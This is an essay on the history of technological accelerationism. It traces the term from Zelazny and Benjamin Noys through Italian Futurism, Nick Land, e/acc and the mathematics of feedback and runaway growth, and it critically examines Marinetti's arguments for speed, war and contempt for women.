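# Technological accelerationism from Italian Futurism to the AI movements of the 2020s

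## What accelerationism means and where it has appeared

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological change, or the capitalism that drives it, instead of restraining it. Its supporters have included Marxists, enemies of democracy, and Silicon Valley investors, who disagree about where the process leads. Some want technology to carry people out of capitalism, while others want capitalism to run without government control. All are impatient with the usual responses to disruptive change, which are to slow it down or to shelter people from it.

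A critic coined the term "accelerationism" in 2008. He and others then applied it to earlier movements, the oldest of which is usually Italian Futurism, the art and political movement that F. T. Marinetti founded in 1909. Neither Marinetti nor the French philosophers of the 1970s who were the label's first targets called themselves accelerationists, so the history of the word has to be told separately from the history of the idea.

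### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of the term is in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). It takes place on a planet where the crew of a ship from Earth use their technology to live as Hindu gods, ruling over everyone else's descendants. A few of the gods want to give the technology away. In a scene quoted in Shmoop's study guide *Accelerationism*, a character named Tak calls this policy "a simple doctrine of sharing" that would lift the people below to the level of the gods. The hero is a Buddha who, according to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, leads a rebellion in which Buddhism and Accelerationism become one movement. Its members do not propose to make things worse in order to make them better.

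Economists use *accelerationism* in a sense unrelated to the rest of this history. Wiktionary's entry quotes Arthur Okun applying the word in 1975 to the theory that inflation keeps rising as long as unemployment stays below a critical rate.

The political meaning comes from Benjamin Noys, a British professor of critical theory, who intended it as a criticism. He introduced "a term I've coined" in a blog post of 20 October 2008, *Accelerationism* (2008), adding that someone might have proposed it without his knowledge. Two later sources instead credit his book *The Persistence of the Negative*. The University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, a statement that Noys's employer wrote for Britain's national research assessment, dates the coinage to the book's publication in 2010, and David Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?* (2015) also credits the book. Eurozine's *Benjamin Noys*, an author's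 note from before the book came out, confirms that the blog was his and that the publisher planned the book for September 2010.

The two dates probably belong to one piece of writing. In the post, Noys names *The Persistence of the Negative* and quotes his own definition, which matches almost word for word the one that Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, attributes to him. The term therefore reached a printed book in 2010, but others were already using it by then. Three days after the post, the critic Mark Fisher took it up on his blog k-punk, in *Frankensteinian surgeon of the cities* (2008), and in June 2010 the blog Marginal Utility (2010) called it "a useful term" for a variant of the old Marxist idea of heightening capitalism's contradictions.

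Noys described accelerationism as an exotic form of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse. Its reasoning is that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should want more capitalism. Noys named the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* as the central text of this tendency and found it unsafe. He preferred the critic Walter Benjamin's image of revolution as passengers reaching for a train's emergency brake.

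Noys was replying to a blog by Alex Williams, then a young theorist, who had toyed with the idea of speeding the system up until it collapsed. Five years later Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto that adopted Noys's word but changed its meaning to a programme for using technology better. In 2014 Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian gathered the texts into an anthology. Their *Introduction* calls accelerationism "a political heresy", the belief that the only radical response to capitalism is to accelerate its uprooting and alienating tendencies. This is still fairly close to the position Noys was criticising and some distance from the manifesto. The blogger Xenogothic complains in *Nowhere Fast* (2023) that most people, including many self-described accelerationists, don't know what accelerationism claims.

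### Three claims under one name

People use the word "accelerationism" for three separate claims: that change is speeding up, that nobody can stop it, and that people ought to speed it up further. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others.

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa believes that social life is speeding up and deplores it. Noys cites him at the start of *Malign Velocities* (2014), a history of accelerationism. The online magazine 421 presents accelerationism as a philosophy that recommends nothing. In its account, acceleration is the present condition, and the only true thing to say about it is that there is no way back.

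Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, starts *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* from the engineering concept of negative feedback, in which a device such as a thermostat corrects every drift and so keeps a system stable. In positive feedback, a process's output increases its own rate, as when people use better tools to build better tools. Land connects this runaway process with deterritorialization, a word that the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari invented for the way capitalism loosens people, goods and desires from fixed customs and places. He calls deterritorialization "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about".

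Williams, by contrast, called for acceleration because he thought little of it was happening. In his view, capitalism in 2013 delivered slightly better gadgets amid political inertia and cultural standstill. He accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, since things can move fast within a set of rules that never changes.

There is also some tension between saying that nobody can stop the process and urging people to hasten it, since the urging seems pointless if the process will happen anyway. An accelerationist can reasonably answer that people can delay what they cannot prevent, and that delay harms people. But this answer relies on a judgement about what is good, which a description of feedback does not contain. Accelerationists make that judgement in very different ways, and much of their disagreement follows from it.

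### The variants

The paper *Is there a Future for Accelerationism?* takes the practical approach of distinguishing the variants by what their supporters want to accelerate.

Right accelerationists want to speed up technocapital, Land's name for technology and markets as a single process that drives itself, and to free it from democratic control. Land took this position later in his career, when he allied himself with neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement around the American blogger Curtis Yarvin.

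Left accelerationists want to take over the technology that capitalism has built and develop it for a society beyond capitalism. They think capitalism holds technology back, so only collective political action can realize technology's potential.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and calls for developing artificial intelligence and increasing energy use as fast as possible. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. E/acc is close to techno-optimism, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described in 2023 as the belief that technology and free markets can solve every material problem.

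Violent far-right groups use the word for a different doctrine, the idea of deliberately provoking social collapse. Extremism researchers at GNET call this militant accelerationism.

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, the preface to a new edition of his book, Noys (2025) reports that the movement has largely exhausted itself, above all on the left, where it survives in "more sober and restrained forms". He thinks the right version has proved strong and persistent. Srnicek and Williams dropped the word from *Inventing the Future*, the book that followed their manifesto, which supports his view of the left. Noys blames the failure on a lack of critical thought about technology. He argues that the left accelerationists saw that many of their comrades feared machines, and merely replaced that fear with love.

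Noys's evidence about the right is weaker, with only two examples, the violent far right and e/acc. The violent groups share little with Land except the word "accelerationism", and without them his claim rests on e/acc alone. He counts e/acc as right accelerationism because its supporters want deregulated technology and, he says, borrow ideas from Land. But e/acc doesn't fit the definition at the start of his essay, which describes accelerationism as a movement that aims at a postcapitalist future. Accelerationism has nearly vanished by that definition, but if the term covers anyone who wants to speed up technology or capitalism, it has moved from philosophy blogs into companies.

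### The episodes

The table lists the main episodes in chronological order. Several are included only because later accelerationists drew on them or critics have seen a likeness to accelerationism.

| Date | Episode | Main figures | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Italian Futurism | F. T. Marinetti | A manifesto in praise of speed, machines and war |
| 1917 to 1920s | Russian Futurism and the early Soviet enthusiasm for machines | Vladimir Mayakovsky, Aleksei Gastev | Poetry and factory discipline in the service of revolution and rapid industrial growth |
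| 1940s | Cybernetics | Norbert Wiener | A general theory of feedback in machines and animals, with no call for speed |
| 1972 | *Anti-Oedipus* | Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari | The suggestion that the revolutionary path may be to push deterritorialization further |
| 1990s | Warwick | Nick Land, Sadie Plant and their Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, founded in 1995 | Technocapital as a runaway process that leaves human beings behind |
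| 1990s | Silicon Valley | Kevin Kelly and *Wired* magazine | The internet and free markets as the start of a new economic age |
| 2013 | Left manifesto, *#Accelerate* | Nick Srnicek, Alex Williams | A left-wing programme for taking over capitalist technology |
| 2022 | Effective accelerationism | Guillaume Verdon, at first under a pseudonym | A call for the fastest possible growth in AI and energy use |
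| 2023 | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Marc Andreessen | The case for technology and free markets, from a leading investor |
| 2026 | American AI policy | The White House, Congress, the states, AI companies | Conflict over how far to regulate AI, and over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law |

Other writers would draw up a different list. *Is there a Future for Accelerationism?* divides the history into three waves, the first in France after the student revolt of 1968, with Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard and the sociologist Jean Baudrillard. The second wave is the Warwick group, and the third is the writers who adopted the name after the 2008 financial crisis. Noys starts with Futurism and continues through the Russian Revolution to the dance music and cyberpunk fiction of the 1990s.

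Noys builds this longer line by starting with the French books, because they were the first to state the strategy openly, and using them to interpret earlier and later moments. He says he chose "certain moments" and did not aim at a complete account. That is a legitimate method of criticism. But a historian who searches the past for things that resemble French theory of the 1970s will find them, so the resemblance is not evidence that one movement passed its ideas to the next.

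### Influence and resemblance, causing and welcoming

Almost every row of the table therefore raises two questions: whether a likeness between movements comes from influence or coincidence, and whether a movement caused the policy that suited it.

A resemblance between two movements is a reason to look for influence, but establishing influence takes evidence of a connection, such as a quotation, a translation, a teacher, a friendship or an acknowledged debt. Fisher's 2008 post is a very clear case, since he refers to Noys, uses the new word and discusses the same book by Lyotard within three days. More specific shared features are stronger evidence, because two people can easily admire fast machines without having heard of each other but are unlikely to come up with the same odd phrase independently. Two movements can also resemble each other because their members read the same author. Noys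 compares accelerationism with Futurism partly because both gave the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche a central place, and that would explain much of the resemblance even if no accelerationist had read Marinetti.

It is uncertain how Noys came to use the word "accelerationism". The journalist Andy Beckett wrote in the *Guardian* in 2017 that Noys had "borrowed" it from Zelazny, and Wiktionary reproduces the sentence. By Noys's own account, he had read *Lord of Light*, later found out that the term occurs in it, and attributed his use of it to his unconscious. Some influence is likely, because he had read the novel and the word is rare. Deliberate borrowing is harder to support, since in 2008 he believed the word was his own. The meaning he gave it did not come from Zelazny.

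In the 1990s Land celebrated deregulation and privatisation as forces that would dissolve the existing social order, an outlook Noys at the time called "Deleuzian Thatcherism". Land gave these policies a strange new justification but had no part in causing them, since Margaret Thatcher's governments had already deregulated finance and sold off state industries.

A movement is more likely to have caused a policy if its members asked for it before officials decided on it and had some way of reaching those officials, such as a post in government, a role in drafting the policy or money for a campaign. Even then, the policy might have been adopted without them. Companies that expect to profit from light regulation will press for it whether or not a philosophy recommends it, and a government that fears a foreign rival may want faster technology for its own reasons. The strongest evidence of a movement's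 influence is a feature of the policy that reflects the movement's ideas and that those other interests would not have added. A movement can also have a weaker influence by supplying the language officials use to defend a decision they would have made anyway, which affects the public argument more than the policy.

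## The Futurist argument that speed is good in itself

Marinetti began as a Symbolist poet and founded Futurism in reaction against Symbolism, which prized dreams and nostalgia. In *The Foundation and Manifesto of Futurism*, which the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* printed on 20 February 1909, he describes talking all night with friends and then racing through the streets in three cars. Two cyclists wobbled into his path, and he compares them to two persuasive but contradictory arguments. He swerved because they bored him, and his car landed upside down in a ditch full of factory mud. He climbed out delighted and dictated eleven theses.

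In his theses, Marinetti praises danger, insomnia and the punch in the face. He calls a racing car more beautiful than the *Victory of Samothrace*, the ancient Greek statue in the Louvre. He wants to glorify war, which he calls "the world's only hygiene", and contempt for woman, and to demolish museums and libraries. He ends by refusing to listen to objections.

Marinetti gave his reasons for loving speed in the founding manifesto and in his book *Le Futurisme* (1911), above all in the chapters "Multiplied Man and the Reign of the Machine" and "Electric War". He gave more in "The New Religion-Morality of Speed", a manifesto of May 1916 included in *Manifesti e scritti vari* (2015), a posthumous electronic collection.

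It is unclear how seriously Marinetti meant all this. Mark Ford, reviewing *Selected Poems and Related Prose* in the London Review of Books, describes the manifestos as a shrewd mix of outrage, bullying and self-parody. But Marinetti kept insisting that he wasn't joking. For example, he declared "without smiling" that wings lie asleep in human flesh.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the texts give roughly this argument:

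1. Life is struggle, and its value lies in the energy that people throw into it.
2. Machines multiply human energy.
3. Reverence for the past drains it.
4. So speed is good and slowness is evil.

Marinetti states the premise about struggle in thesis 7, where he finds beauty only in struggle and calls poetry a violent assault on unknown forces. (Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* points out that Marc Andreessen borrowed the thesis in 2023 and replaced "poetry" with "technology".) In his 1911 book Marinetti defends the premise by attacking the anarchists, who in his view halt human evolution at a stupid paradise of universal peace. Futurists believe in endless becoming, so they can't accept any final state. He offers thin evidence, asking who can deny that a strong man eats and sleeps better after knocking down his enemy.

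In 1916, Marinetti defended machines by arguing that the car continued a very old ambition. Early man, he wrote, despised the big, slow rivers because they moved at his own walking pace, and envied the torrents. People tamed horses to go faster, then used electricity and fuel to make engines their allies. Marinetti claimed that speed multiplies human energy a hundredfold and would give people mastery over time and space.

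Marinetti argues against museums as if each person had a fixed stock of energy. He says that admiring an old painting means pouring feeling into a funeral urn, and that visitors leave exhausted, with less energy to create. He allows one visit a year, with flowers for the *Mona Lisa*, and lets the dying, the sick and prisoners enjoy the past because they have no future. He doesn't show that old art exhausts healthy visitors. In 1911 he writes that the past is necessarily inferior to the future, and adds, "We want it to be so."

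The rule against the past ought to apply to Futurists too, and Marinetti accepted this at first. He gave his friends about ten years, after which younger men should throw them into the wastebasket like useless manuscripts. Noys takes this as typical of avant-garde movements, which expect the forces they release to overtake them. Marinetti nevertheless led the movement until he died in 1944. In *To Measure Futurism*, the historian Claudio Fogu describes the "forward-looking commemorations" that Marinetti published in the 1930s, honouring Italian classics from Dante onwards. Marinetti found simultaneity in the Renaissance poet Ariosto and a little "aeropoetry" in Tasso. By then "futurist" had become a quality that the art of any century might have. This view is more sensible, but it gives up the claim that the past as such drains the living.

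Marinetti concluded the argument in 1916 by announcing a new good, speed, and a new evil, slowness. Christian morality, he wrote, had protected the body from excess and developed the inner life, but it had lost its purpose because nothing divine was left in it. He defined speed as the synthesis of all courage in action, with contempt for obstacles and a desire for the new, and slowness as the analysis of all stagnant prudence, passive and pacifist.

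Speed would be good if it simply meant courage, but Marinetti also praises speed in the ordinary, measurable sense. He wants people to kneel before a gyroscopic compass turning 20,000 times a minute, calls petrol divine, admires a star for covering 241 kilometres a second, and hopes to see the Danube run in a straight line at 300 kilometres an hour. Nothing he has said about courage shows that any of this is good, because a passenger can sleep through a fast train journey and a patient can face a slow illness bravely.

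Marinetti partly notices the problem. Early in the 1916 manifesto, he praises the straight line as a mark of divinity that human life gains through speed. A few pages later, he calls speed in a straight line coarse and unconscious, and reserves absolute beauty for the double bend, where the driver fights the road, the air and the car's own weight. He explains that speed has to vary or the mind takes no part in it. So he seems to value the driver's alertness and control, and high speed only as a way to get them.

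That fits how Marinetti wrote about his own body. In *To My Pegasus* (1908), an ode to a racing car, he shouts "Faster, faster!" and rejoices at losing contact with the earth. In 1916 he recalled that on his first flight he felt his chest open like a great hole and the sky pour in. Sayaka Yokota likewise argues in *The Futurist's Perception of the Body* that his acute physical sensibility shaped his art more than any love of machines that reject humanity.

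### War and contempt for women

The praise of war follows from the rest of the doctrine, so it can't be dismissed as bluster. If struggle gives life its value, peace is a kind of death, and Marinetti says as much when he calls international friendship an intensive cultivation of cowardice. In 1916, with Italy a year into the First World War, he called war the necessary *collaudo* of an army, using the word for the test run of an engine or machine.

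Marinetti's contempt for women is part of the same reasoning, because he thought affection slows men down. In his second manifesto, "Let's Murder the Moonshine" (April 1909), he says that Futurist nerves demand war and despise woman because he fears pleading arms around his knees on the morning of departure. Two years later he compared love to an enormous leash by which the sun keeps the earth in its orbit.

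By then he was also explaining that he meant something narrower than people thought. In his 1911 book he says that Futurists despise woman as a reservoir of love, the fatal and fragile woman of Romantic poetry. He allows that equality between the sexes would be a reasonable subject if women had received the same education as men over many generations, but he still calls women, in their present condition, absolutely inferior in character and intelligence. He supports the suffragettes because he expects women's votes to wreck parliaments and destroy the family, and he welcomes both results. The Italian text of thesis 10 lists feminism among the enemies, while the French reprint in the 1911 book leaves it out. The omission suited his audience at the Lyceum Club, a women's club in London, where he gave a lecture that drew on the book.

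The explanation softens the insult but does not withdraw it. Marinetti wants even a mother's love to disappear, because it holds the family together and so obstructs the man of the future. He dreams of a "mechanical son", produced by will alone, whom no woman would have to bear.

### From beautiful machines to the reign of the machine

Marinetti begins "Multiplied Man" by proposing that the machine replace woman, the Romantic ideal of beauty. He describes train drivers washing their locomotives as tenderly as lovers. During a recent French rail strike, he says, the organisers of sabotage couldn't persuade a single driver to damage his own engine. Car owners and factory managers tell him that motors have moods and will give two or three times their calculated output if treated with respect. He takes these remarks as a sign that someone will soon discover the laws of a real sensibility in machines,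 and concludes that people must prepare for the "inevitable identification of man with the motor".

Marinetti draws on Lamarck, the French naturalist who held that animals pass on to their young the bodily changes that use produces. He argues that life among machines and constant shocks would breed a new human type, cruel, omniscient and combative. Good pilots would grow a keel on the breastbone, like birds that fly well. Goodness, tenderness and love, which he regards as poisons that eat away vital energy, would vanish. Men could start training now by reducing their need for affection to that of certain forty-year-old bachelors, who satisfy it with a poodle.

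Marinetti's conclusion doesn't follow from the beauty of machines. A person can find a locomotive beautiful and want only to ride it. The drivers' devotion shows that people grow fond of the things they work with, as sailors do of ships, and the strikers may have spared their engines because they expected to need them again. Inheritance doesn't work the way his argument requires. If machines were making people cruel, that would usually be a reason to keep some distance from them.

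It's also unclear whether Marinetti wants machines to rule. His French word *règne* means both a reign and a kingdom of nature, as in the plant kingdom, and he uses it in the second sense when he announces that the kingdom of the plant is over. In thesis 5 he praises the man at the steering wheel, and in 1916 he calls metals, fuel and electricity an army of slaves, hostile but sufficiently tame. He wants some men to become as hard as machines and then dominate everything else. His argument depends on the premise that whoever has the most energy ought to prevail, which comes from his view of life as struggle. Given that premise, he no longer needs to appeal to the beauty of the machine.

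In *The Promethean Gap*, the social theorist Alberto Toscano explains why Marinetti is hardly troubled by the question of whether people or machines rule. Marinetti's favourite machine is the aeroplane, a single dangerous object that a hero can mount like a wild animal. Factory machinery, by contrast, is a system of replaceable parts that sets the pace for the people who tend it. In factories, where machines already governed people, Marinetti mostly noticed that uneducated workers had picked up a "metallic flair".

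### Abundance without economics

Marinetti comes closest to saying what machines are for in "Electric War", where he imagines Italy a hundred years on. The sea drives two million dynamos, and huge accumulators along the Apennines store the power. Trains sow the plains two or three times a year, and electricity makes forests grow rapidly on the mountainsides. People read books made of nickel, which have a hundred thousand pages and cost eight francs. Hunger, poverty and what he calls the bitter social question have disappeared. Nobody does degrading work, and people do muscular labour only for hygiene, pleasure and struggle.

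Marinetti knew that machines could make people better off, but he shows little interest in this. He describes with delight a world he imagines, where everyone eats easily and can therefore put their strength into rivalry. Twenty-five syndicates (the French word covers both trade unions and business cartels) govern this world and fight over outlets for their surplus goods. Then comes the first electric war, in which one army sucks the air away from the other with giant pumps and fills the vacuum with lightning. He describes with the same delight how the wheels of this intense civilisation have meanwhile pulverised the weak and infirm.

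He has no theory of markets. He doesn't describe prices guiding production, and he values competition because it is a fight. He doesn't predict runaway growth either, although he is sure that progress will continue. Positive feedback appears only once, in a gruesome passage where he reports that Japanese merchants were digging up skeletons from the battlefields of Manchuria because charcoal from human bones improved a new explosive. He says that more skeletons would mean more explosive, "and so much the better".

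Marinetti also refuses to weigh benefits against harms. He says that progress is always right, even when it is a thief, an arsonist or a murderer, and that nobody should put it on trial. The French aviator Louis Blériot had remarked that progress still needed many corpses, and Marinetti asks for enough to fill the Atlantic. He finds nothing more beautiful than the scaffolding of an unfinished house, and he counts the builder who falls from it as part of that beauty. If no result can count against progress, calling it good tells us nothing about its results. These pages support Noys's claim that Futurism turned technology from a social reality into a mythic force.

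Fogu recounts that in 1914 two of Marinetti's followers, Bruno Corra and Emilio Settimelli, proposed to price works of art by the brain energy needed to produce them, with laws to regulate "the commerce of genius". This measure counts the artist's effort but not whether anyone benefits from the work.

Toscano cites the critic Jeffrey Schnapp, who contrasts the Futurists with the efficiency experts of the period, led by the American engineer Frederick Taylor. The experts wanted workers and machines to save energy and avoid fatigue, while the Futurists valued the propeller for its danger and unreliability.

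One argument in the book doesn't depend on speed being good in itself. Marinetti says the most forgetful and machine-minded nation will win the coming wars because it will also be the richest, so Italy mustn't enter them weighed down by its past. A reader who dislikes speed could accept this argument, but it justifies only as much speed as Italy needs to keep up with its rivals and gives no reason to worship speed.

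### Nietzsche, Bergson and Sorel

English newspapers called the Futurists Nietzscheans, and Marinetti wrote a whole chapter denying it. He objected that Nietzsche's superman was a product of the library, made from the rotting corpses of Apollo, Mars and Bacchus. Marinetti's own multiplied man was an enemy of books and a pupil of the machine. Fogu calls this a "desecrating misreading" and sees it as evidence that Marinetti knew of the label from very early on.

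Marinetti's denial of Nietzsche's influence is itself good evidence that he knew Nietzsche's work, and the debts are easy to see. Marinetti writes of man surpassing himself, treats pity as a weakness, and in 1916 replaces an old good and evil with new ones, as Nietzsche might have. Nietzsche had also argued, in an essay of 1874, that too much history weakens the living, although he thought they needed some of it. But Marinetti didn't get his love of speed from Nietzsche, who mocked the haste of modern life and, in the preface to *Daybreak*, called himself a friend of *lento*, the slow tempo.

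Henri Bergson, the most famous French philosopher of the day, taught that analysis cuts a moving reality into fixed pieces, while intuition enters into the movement. Marinetti makes the same division in 1916, when he writes that the essence of speed is intuitive synthesis and the essence of slowness is rational analysis. Two writers could arrive at that division separately, but a sentence in the 1911 book is less likely to be a coincidence. Marinetti writes there that Futurist free verse expresses the self in its perpetual becoming, as a succession of lyrical states that excludes any "reciprocal exteriority". Bergson's *Time and Free Will* (1889) describes the inner self in almost the same words, as succession without reciprocal exteriority. Marinetti may have picked up the phrase second-hand from other French poets, but it goes back to Bergson.

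Marinetti changed Bergson's doctrine a good deal. One of Bergson's best-known examples is a lump of sugar in a glass of water. Whoever wants to drink has to wait until it melts, because real time can't be hurried. For Marinetti, a fast car does mechanically what intuition does, since it brings distant places together as a poet's analogy brings together distant things.

The case for Georges Sorel is weaker. Sorel was a French engineer turned social theorist whose *Reflections on Violence* (1908) defended the general strike as a myth, an image that moves people to act whether or not it comes true. He thought proletarian violence could restore a decadent society's energy. Marinetti shared his scorn for parliaments and his belief that violence was invigorating, and in 1910 he lectured on its beauty and necessity to audiences of workers among whom Sorel's ideas were current. He also called for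 an "artificial optimism" and said that Futurists had to kill their own determinism every day to believe in propaganda, which comes close to Sorel's idea of myth. But Sorel saw violence as part of the struggle between classes, while Marinetti saw it as the task of the nation and the young. Marinetti acknowledges "five or six" forerunners and names seven, including Émile Zola and Walt Whitman, but not Sorel, Nietzsche or Bergson.

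### Why the argument appealed in Milan

Italy industrialised late, then quickly from the 1890s in a few northern cities, including Milan. Within a few years, people in Milan saw electric trams and car factories arrive, while foreigners still visited Italy for its ruins. Marinetti resented those visitors and complained that they treated Italians as serenaders, tour guides and beggars. The argument that the past drains a people's strength was flattering to readers who were tired of living in a country known for its past.

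Marinetti had not always liked the new city. Toscano quotes a 1901 essay in which he describes Milan as a dungeon without horizon or sky, where tram wires form prison bars overhead and an Italian artist is "like a fish out of water". Toscano follows the art historian Christine Poggi, who reads the later cult of speed as a way of mastering this distress, in which the man overwhelmed by crowds and traffic imagines himself as a projectile. Nobody can verify this diagnosis, but the essay does show that the distress came eight years before the manifesto. Toscano adds that the factory workers and tram passengers Marinetti feared were more modern figures than his heroic pilots.

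### Lewis, Gramsci and Benjamin

The English painter and writer Wyndham Lewis, himself a modern artist, attacked Futurism in the first issue of his magazine *Blast* (1914). He called automobilism, his word for Marinetti's creed, a bore: "Elephants are VERY BIG. Motor cars go quickly." He saw no more reason to fuss about cars than about knives and forks. In his 1937 memoirs he recalls telling Marinetti, with an ethnic slur that Toscano calls racist, that Italians went on too much about machines, which the English had had for ages. Marinetti replied that the English had never understood their machines or known the intoxication of travelling at a kilometre a minute. Lewis said he hated anything that went too quickly, because then it wasn't there, and Marinetti answered that it was there only when it went quickly.

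Lewis wrote his account more than twenty years later, and it favors him, but his objection is still strong. If machines excite people because they are new, the excitement is particular to Italy in 1909 and will wear off. Marinetti appeals to the driver's experience, but a feeling of intoxication doesn't show that speed is good. Lewis had nothing against machines in art. Toscano cites the critic Fredric Jameson, who finds the energy of the machine in Lewis's hammering sentences.

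Antonio Gramsci, who would soon help found the Italian Communist Party, was at first far more generous. In an article of January 1921 he called the Futurists revolutionaries in culture because, he argued, they had understood that an age of big industry and great workers' cities needed new forms of art and language when the socialists hadn't even considered the question. He did not praise their politics. In 1922 he told Trotsky that workers had read the Futurist magazine *Lacerba* in large numbers before the war, and that the movement had since lost its character. In his prison notebooks he contemptuously compared the Futurists to schoolboys who ran away from a Jesuit college, made a noise in the nearby woods, and came back under the warden's rod.

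The two judgements are compatible because Gramsci had approved of the demolition of academic culture, which does not require a view about who should own the machines afterwards. Marinetti had no view on ownership, except to predict that abundance would make the question disappear, and he returned to authority through Mussolini.

Walter Benjamin criticises Futurism in "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction" (1936). He quotes a later Marinetti manifesto, written for the invasion of Ethiopia, which calls war beautiful because it begins the metallisation of the human body. Benjamin argues that fascism lets the masses express themselves while leaving property as it is. He thinks that turning politics into a spectacle in this way always ends in war, because only war can make full use of modern technology without changing who owns it. When property relations prevent society from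 using its machines, speed and energy naturally, they are used unnaturally, in war. He concludes that humanity has become so estranged from itself that it can enjoy its own destruction as a work of art.

Marinetti would hardly have denied the part about enjoyment. In 1909 he wrote that art can only be violence, cruelty and injustice, and a war diary that Toscano quotes describes a dead airman's burning brain as "a delicate little machine". The economic part is more contentious. Politics staged as spectacle has not always led to war, and states with quite different property systems have fought wars with modern weapons. But the economic part applies well to Marinetti, whose syndicates in "Electric War" fight because they have more goods than they can sell.

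## The argument from self-reinforcing growth, from cybernetics to Nick Land

Marinetti loved speed but, unlike Nick Land, had no account of what produces it. Land argues that markets and machines feed each other's growth, and that this growth will continue whether or not people like it. He took the idea of feedback from mid-twentieth-century engineers and mathematicians, most of whom regarded a runaway process as a fault to fix.

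### Correction, growth and runaway growth

Feedback means that a system's present state affects how it changes next. Let x be a quantity, such as the temperature of a room or the population of a country, and let dx/dt be the rate at which it changes.

In negative feedback, the system moves back towards a target x*:

dx/dt = −k(x − x*)

x falls when it is above the target and rises when it is below. The constant k sets the strength of the correction. If k is 0.02 a year, the gap between x and its target halves every 35 years, whatever its initial size.

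The simplest positive feedback is exponential growth, as in a savings account with compound interest:

dx/dt = kx

Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows faster as it gets larger, but its percentage growth rate, k, stays the same. With k at 0.02 a year, x doubles about every 35 years and never becomes infinite.

Some processes might grow faster than that. Suppose that each addition also makes everything already there more productive, so that the percentage rate rises along with x:

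dx/dt = kx²

Here 1/x falls by k every year. Since it starts at 1/x₀, it reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), where x becomes infinite. If k·x₀ is 0.02 a year, growth again starts at 2 per cent, but x doubles after 25 years, doubles again in half that time, and diverges at year 50.

| Year | Exponential growth, as a multiple of the start | Growth under kx², as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
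| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

After ten years the two curves differ by less than the error in most social statistics, so early data rarely show which one a process is following. If the growth equation raises x to a power below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. With any power above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date. No real quantity can be infinite, so the equation must stop being true by then.

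### Friday, 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), the best-known trial of such an equation, fitted one to world population. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born cybernetician at the University of Illinois, had edited the proceedings of the conferences where the theory of feedback took shape.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed the reverse for people. Because human beings communicate and form coalitions, a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its percentage growth rate would rise with its size. The paper's three authors fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. On the best-fitting curve, the number of people added each year was proportional to the population raised to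 the power 2.01, almost exactly its square. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, and it became infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day in the title was a joke, but the authors calculated that Napoleon, using the same method, could have got the date right to within 30 years.

The curve held up well for decades. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was ahead of the prediction in 1994 too. Then the curve rose steeply and population fell behind it. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when the world had 7.8 billion. On November 13, 2026, the predicted doomsday, there were roughly 8.3 billion.

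The forecast in *Doomsday* failed because population growth slowed, and scarcity did not cause the slowdown. Birth rates fell furthest in countries with plenty of food, schooling and contact with the rest of the world, where von Foerster's reasoning would predict the fastest growth. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, nevertheless attributes the failure to the model's lack of a limit on resources. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the late 1960s and then declined, while the formula needed it to reach 2.7 per cent by 1990. For nearly thirty years, the total population seemed to fit the formula even though the mechanism that was supposed to drive it had stopped working.

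Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to prevent runaway population growth. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just above two children, and expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Birth rates later fell mostly without one. Some governments, China's above all, pushed hard for smaller families, but mostly couples chose to have fewer children.

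The historian Henry Adams made an even earlier prediction of this sort. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that he extended the doubling of coal output to human thought, and in 1909 expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. (This Mark Fisher is a political scientist, not the critic who wrote the blog k-punk.) Fisher and Severini also describe the view of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology levels off but thinks a steeper one always takes over, so that overall growth stays exponential. Computing hardware has grown roughly this way so far, but that doesn't show that the next technology will always arrive on time.

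### Wiener's corrections and Maruyama's city

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, worked during the Second World War on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A gun that over-corrects swings back and forth and misses, so the useful kind of feedback is negative feedback, which shrinks the error. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A cat chasing a mouse and a torpedo seeking a ship both have a purpose, because both keep correcting their course towards a target. By this definition, a runaway process has no purpose, since it has no target.

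Wiener carried this preference into politics. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he attacked the American belief that free competition corrects itself. He saw the market as a game in which players form and betray coalitions, producing booms, slumps and wars. Like later accelerationists, he thought capitalism was unstable, but he took this as a reason to want better controls.

Magoroh Maruyama, a Japanese systems theorist, gave amplifying loops a more respectable role in "The Second Cybernetics" (1963). He imagines a farmer who settles on an empty plain where every spot is equally good. Others settle nearby, somebody opens a shop, and in time there is a city. Nothing about the plain explains the city's location. The farmer chose the spot by accident, and the city grew almost entirely because settlement attracted more settlement. Maruyama thought that living things and cultures grew more complex through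 loops of this kind.

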